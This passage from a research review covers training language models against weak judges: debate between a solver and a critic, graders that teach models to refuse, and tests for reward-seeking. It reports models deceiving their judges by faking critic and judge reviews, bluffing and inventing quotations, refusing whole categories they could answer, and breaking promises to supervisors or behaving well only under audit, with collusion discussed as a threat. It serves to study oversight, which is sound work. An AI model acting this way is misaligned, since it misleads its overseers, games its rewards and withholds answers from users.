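2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all the visible text and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, and the share of verdicts in the solver's favour is the solver's reward, r.
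4. The critic receives 1 − r.

If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so one player's reward can rise only if the other's falls.

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both the solver and the critic, and is trained in both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This simulates a developer using last year's model to train this year's.

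The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the model for matching it. They report results on problems kept out of training.

After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver's answers improve.

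### What the solver learned without a critic

In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. As in Zhou's self-play experiment, it was easier for the solver to convince the judge than to be right. But this solver could reason freely and still had room to improve at maths, so the failure can happen even when a model has a good chance of earning its reward honestly.

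One of the published solutions is to a problem about a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top one, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver answered 128, assuming that letter 9 arrives straight after lunch and is typed first. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

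This run had no critic, but the solver's prompt had warned it to expect one. Below its argument, the solver wrote imaginary reviews of its own work, in which the critic "can't find flaws" and the judge praises the logic. The solver then declared an "easy win", and the real judge accepted the answer.

About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer who read a few solutions would notice the trick and could filter out such remarks, so a simple fix might remove part of debate's advantage over this baseline. The solver also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed, and these tactics would be harder to filter out.

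Tricks like these also carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the model rewarded using the answer key earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on all of them.

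### What changed with a critic

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In terms of the rates used so far:

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (pass rate × (1 − pass rate))]

For a judge with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a solver that is right 70% of the time, this comes to 0.61, almost the same as the judge's discrimination of 0.6.

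The MCC fell steadily during training without a critic. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on fresh problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key gives a rough upper limit for this kind of training, so the researchers ask how much of the distance to it debate recovers:

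(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

That 45% is a ratio of two small differences, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If that figure had been one percentage point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. The researchers pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs to estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak beats the baseline's. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

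Stability matters more than these two points. The researchers found each run's peak by measuring accuracy with the key. A developer without a key sees only the reward, which in the baseline kept rising after accuracy began to fall. They would probably train past the peak and end up with a model whose accuracy is below 72.6%. In the debate runs, accuracy plateaued about 40% of the way through training, so a developer who stopped much later would have lost little accuracy.

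Some of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic were useless. Training a solver alone at the lower rate would help show how much the critic contributed. Some evidence suggests that the contest had settled and was not merely slow. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in one run, neither side was consistently improving after about 40% of the training.

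At its best, the critic performed as debate is meant to work. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The solver derived a lower limit for one of the sums and wrongly assumed that the sum could reach it, which gave an answer of about 15.86 instead of the true minimum of about 15.97. In a few sentences, the critic pointed out that no positive numbers produce that limit. The judge confirmed this point and rejected the answer without solving the problem itself.

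### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's visible text, the critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe the longer argument. Accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, the solver gets the same low reward for right and wrong answers, so it has nothing to learn from.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and left the private reasoning unrestricted. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless something restrains the players. A drawback of the limit is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

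Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Its usual prompt included instructions to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. Another prompt had it present the strongest case against the solver. Training produced the same behaviour with both prompts because the critic was rewarded for rejections in both cases.

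The critic learned to point out real gaps in the argument, but also to raise quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight verdicts. In one case, the critic claimed that a correct solution about a geometric sequence contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra again and dismissed the objection. The standard judge could check the critic's claims because it reasoned at length. Such checking is one of the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues proposed for debate to help.

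### A judge too weak to check

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals. Nearly all of its valid objections were about copying mistakes. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts got worse much faster than the standard judge's had.

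Letting the solver reply to the critique undid part of the damage. The weakened judge's MCC held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither, and accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been under the standard judge with a critique alone. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that how fast MCC declines may matter more than its level.

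The rebuttals were not good examples of honest argument either. The solver used capitals too, and accused the critic of misconduct. Still, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics than it had with the critique alone. With the standard judge, a rebuttal gave no further advantage, so an overseer who has to rely on a weak judge has more reason to include one.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

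One obvious fix is to reward the critic for honesty. The researchers tried this using the answer key and solutions from a fixed solver. In one version, they rewarded the critic for classifying each solution correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, the critic had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict by defending right answers and attacking wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

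The model could therefore learn which solutions were wrong, and the difficulty was getting the judge to agree. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its initial verdict. Either would limit what debate can achieve. The experiment also used the key in the reward, so an overseer without a key could not use this fix.

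### Players told to mislead

In another test, the researchers prompted the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. It did so at first, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, accuracy recovered to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt, with or without a critic, and debate was still more stable. The researchers think that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way for the solver to win.

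They also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict, this time with the weakened judge. Throughout training, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate, but the solver's accuracy still reached roughly the same peak.

An instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model has already learned, and the researchers call this a relatively mild test. Debate also requires both players to try to win. Two copies of a model that wanted to deceive the judge could cooperate instead, with the critic attacking good solutions and letting bad ones pass. Kenton and colleagues accept this limit and propose debate for models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, in the hope that training keeps them that way.

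### Remedies that did worse

Two changes to the solver-only baseline worsened results. The first showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, since a correct solution might expose the flaws in a wrong one. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The second required the solver to write short numbered steps that the judge could check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

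In preliminary runs, allowing draws in a debate or using a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic helped about as much as one selected for harsh critiques.

The two experiments put the critic under different pressure. Arcadia Alignment selected the best of up to 20 solutions to a single problem, while a solver in training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on thousands of others. A fixed critic may be adequate against selection but fail once the solver has learned which errors it misses. Arcadia Alignment says its method cannot study this kind of universal trick.

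### A study in which the judge got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. They trained a solver and a critic on competition maths with a weaker judge, and compared the result with a solver alone and with training on the answer key. The solver's accuracy rose, and when the weaker of two judges was used, it rose more with debate than without. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from a single random seed.

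A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge's discrimination, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, stays positive. Suppose that 90% of the solver's answers are right, and that the judge at first accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 40% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of its verdicts that are correct falls from about 92% to 46%, but its discrimination falls from 0.55 to 0.35, so right answers are still rewarded more often than wrong ones. An overseer could keep training with this judge but should not use its verdicts to estimate accuracy, because it would accept only 37% of the answers when 90% were right.

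Several differences might explain why the judge held up at DeepMind and not here:

- The task was easier. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why that team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions and earns a reward only for rejections has few real errors to find, so bluffing pays.
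- The critic had more room to write. DeepMind's own critic also took over the game when it had no word limit.
- The weaker judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With a stronger judge, the same decline was slower and less extreme.

The critic speaking last probably isn't the main reason, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main experiment. The studies differ in all these respects, and in their models and training methods, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most. Carro and colleagues, who cite both, call debate a promising way to train models but say preventing exploitation of the judge is an open challenge.

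### Only mathematics so far

Both studies used maths problems whose final answers a program can check, so the researchers knew that accuracy had risen. Because this check ignores the reasoning, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the final answer is right, even after the critic exposes a faulty step. On a task where the reasoning counts, one proven flaw might be enough for the judge to reject the solution.

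In other respects, tasks without a key are likely to be harder, because the judge often cannot check a critic's claim by calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive and flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such tasks. They suggest using a stronger language model, kept out of training, in place of the key. That would reveal only the tricks that do not fool the stronger model.

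The word limit would also need retuning. An overseer without an answer key could notice that a critic was winning nearly every debate and shorten its critiques. But if the critic won only somewhat too often, the overseer could not tell whether the critic was bluffing or the solver was making more mistakes.

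## What a trained model takes over from its grader

Developers usually release a model without the grader that trained it, so after release the grader matters only through what the model learned from it. The model will also face questions the grader never saw. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured what carries over to such questions. The models learned very little from their graders about which answers are right, but a few wrong verdicts could teach them to give up on a whole kind of question.

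### Learning when to say "I don't know"

The models had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. With a perfect grader, answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the answer is more likely right than wrong.

Yue and Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 814 short runs. Each run used 750 questions from PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open, and they tested the model on about 750 others. They compared these graders:

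- an answer key
- five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw only the question and the answer
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also without a key
- one of the small judges, Qwen3.5-9B, with the reference answer
- the untrained model's own majority answer
- artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose.

The small judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted 50% or 35% of the answers. They also tried setting the threshold so that a judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

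Llama answered 83% of the PopQA training questions correctly, so a judge strict enough to accept only 35% of its answers must reject at least 58% of the correct ones (1 − 0.35/0.83), however accurate the judge is. At this setting, the Qwen judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was 0.98.

### Why verdicts on single answers hardly carry over

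One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of the possible wrong answers. After the models were trained with it, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is what chance would give. The models had memorised which wrong answers to the training questions earned a reward.

Zhou's policy misled its judge on new questions by making its answers look plausible, a tactic that works on any question. Yue and Vance similarly found that, in all eight runs, models whose grader rewarded long answers also gave longer answers to new questions.

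Correct verdicts carried over little better. As a baseline, the researchers asked the untrained model each new question 32 times. They had it abstain as often as the trained model did, on the questions where the fewest answers agreed. The table compares the trained models' rewards with the baseline's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Grader in training | Difference in reward | Wrong answers corrected, per 100 questions | Right answers turned wrong, per 100 questions |
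|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sonnet | +0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Judge with the reference answer | +1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Model's own majority answer | −1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The last grader had no information about the correct answers, so its row shows how much training changes answers without that information. Training with the graders that had the answers produced between 0.4 and 1.2 more right answers per 100 questions than training with this one. Training mostly taught the models to judge in one attempt what they could already judge by comparing 32 attempts.

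This result probably depends on the task. Learning who composed one opera does not help identify the composer of another, whereas a method learned on one maths problem may solve the next. In the debate study by Kenton and colleagues, training with an answer key did improve accuracy on new problems. Yue and Vance also penalised the models for moving far from their original behaviour. Without that penalty, 22% to 94% of answers to new questions changed, compared with 8% to 17% with it.

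### How eleven rejections cost a category

Seventeen of the PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered twelve of them correctly before training, and the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, it answered correctly for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer 98% of those 187 questions and 1% of the 65.

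Strictness alone explains part of this loss. An answer key that rejected right answers at random produced models that abstained about as often overall and refused 54% of the former capitals. To find out whether the twelve verdicts caused the rest, the researchers built a grader that copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers.

| Rejected out of twelve | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen refused |
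|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. When the grader rejected none of the twelve answers, one Llama run refused 9% and the other 54%. A second test, with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key, gave a clearer result. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them, and the results of the three runs of each kind did not overlap.

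The reward may explain why four rejections could be enough. If the grader rejects four of Llama's twelve right answers and all five wrong ones, it accepts eight out of 17, or 47%. A model that treats all these questions alike then gets slightly more reward by always saying "I don't know". This may also explain why models became more extreme than their judges. Among the capitals Llama knew, the strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of former capitals and 46% of present ones, while the model trained with it refused 89% and 5%. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Qwen refused only 41% after four rejections, and a rule based on expected reward did not predict the differences between judges.

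Llama could still name most of the former capitals it had refused to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of those questions correctly.

Some runs did lose knowledge. On NQ-open, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, across all kinds of questions, because its reference list was incomplete. Four of six Qwen runs with this key ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, these models were right on only 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

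### Why the usual checks miss the loss

An overseer who looks only at how often a model abstains would not notice the missing category. Across the three datasets, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that abstained at the same rate. The judges changed which questions the models refused, but had little effect on how many of those the models could have answered.

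Average reward is not a much better warning. Llama knew only 11 former capitals among the 750 PopQA test questions. Refusing all 11 loses half a point on each and lowers the average by 0.7 on the 100-point scale. In the second test, average reward was 2.6 points lower when the grader rejected the twelve answers, but runs with the same grader differed by up to 3.4 points.

A panel of judges did not prevent the loss either. When a majority vote of the five small judges was as strict as the single judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. The models then refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals. The judges came from different companies but tended to reject the same answers, as earlier work on correlated errors would suggest. When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

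The panel was nevertheless better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. At a looser setting, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train a model at that setting. An overseer might therefore gain from a panel by making it less strict.

Even moderate strictness is not reliably safe. When single judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 42% of the former capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but only 3% with Gemma and 7% with OLMo. Individual runs with the Qwen and Mistral judges ranged from 10% to 68%.

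A better check is to count a judge's rejections by kind of question before training. This needs no labels if the overseer uses answers that the untrained model gives in at least 31 of 32 attempts, since about nine in ten of those were right. The strict judges rejected 39% to 46% of these answers overall, but 75% of those about former states. The overseer has to choose the right categories, though. Capital questions as a whole had a low rejection rate because most of them were about familiar countries.

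### Using the model's own answers as the key

Since the graders' knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance also tried a reward that needed no judge or labels. They had the untrained model answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Majority-vote rewards can collapse on reasoning tasks when the key changes with the model, but here the key stayed fixed.

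Averaged over the two models and three datasets, this reward did only 0.2 points worse than the answer key. The gap is that small partly because the NQ-open key is faulty. On the other two datasets, the models' own answers did 1.2 points worse on average. Qwen refused to answer on 9% of the former capitals it had known and Llama on 11%, far fewer than with the strict Qwen judge.

The method takes little computing, with 24,000 short answers per training set compared with up to 30,720 judge verdicts per run. Choosing how many answers must agree is harder. On TriviaQA, Qwen was so overconfident that 29 of its 32 answers had to agree before the shared answer was right half the time. With the cutoff at 20, it learned to answer too often and scored 3.4 points lower than when trained with the answer key. Raising the cutoff to 27 removed the shortfall.

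An overseer needs labels to discover this, and 100 may not be enough. In repeated samples of that size, most estimates for Qwen fell between 15 and 31 agreeing answers. Better-informed graders still have an advantage. Sonnet earned 2.0 points more than the model's own answers, and the judge with the reference earned 3.1 more.

### How far the result extends

The experiments used small models and short answers. In 446 further runs with three even smaller models, doubts about kinds of question carried over more weakly, but these runs do not show what would happen with models much larger than 8 billion parameters. The researchers also considered a task in which models could refuse open-ended requests. They trained no models on it because the judges' wrong rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so the task could not test the effect.

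The effect may also depend on the reward for abstaining. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format. The models switched to another format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which a model began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English. Llama had no other way to say "Rome" that the judge would accept, but it could earn half a point by not answering. An overseer should therefore worry most about lost categories when a refusal or a safe stock reply earns partial credit.

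### A policy that models its grader

Llama could learn to avoid former states without any beliefs about what its judge rewarded. A more capable model may form beliefs about its grader and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It differs from reward hacking, which can be just a habit, such as skipping difficult tests. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

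*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post about the same study, gives an example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Such clues are not always visible, and a model may recognise them as a test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

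1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

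The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers applied this test to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
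|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading the first set, so the first set did not make it dishonest. The second set made it mostly honest, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A test in which the model could falsify reports produced a similar pattern. On neutral choices of coding style, the late model sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its preferences among users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

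The evidence for this trend comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, but neither work tests whether task variety explains the different results.

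A reward-seeking policy's behaviour would be harder to predict from its training. Llama's refusals would probably persist under a new grader until further training changed them, whereas a reward-seeking model could change its behaviour as soon as it believed the grader rewarded something else. If it knew its grader had no answer key, it might also work out which errors the grader would miss, instead of finding them by trial and error.

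Hidden audit labels offer less protection against such a policy. It cannot be trained against them, but if it recognises an audit, it can still behave well while the audit lasts. An overseer could run the test by Højmark and colleagues without an answer key, because the test compares two copies of the same model. A large difference between the copies would be evidence of reward-seeking, but a small one might only mean that the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs.
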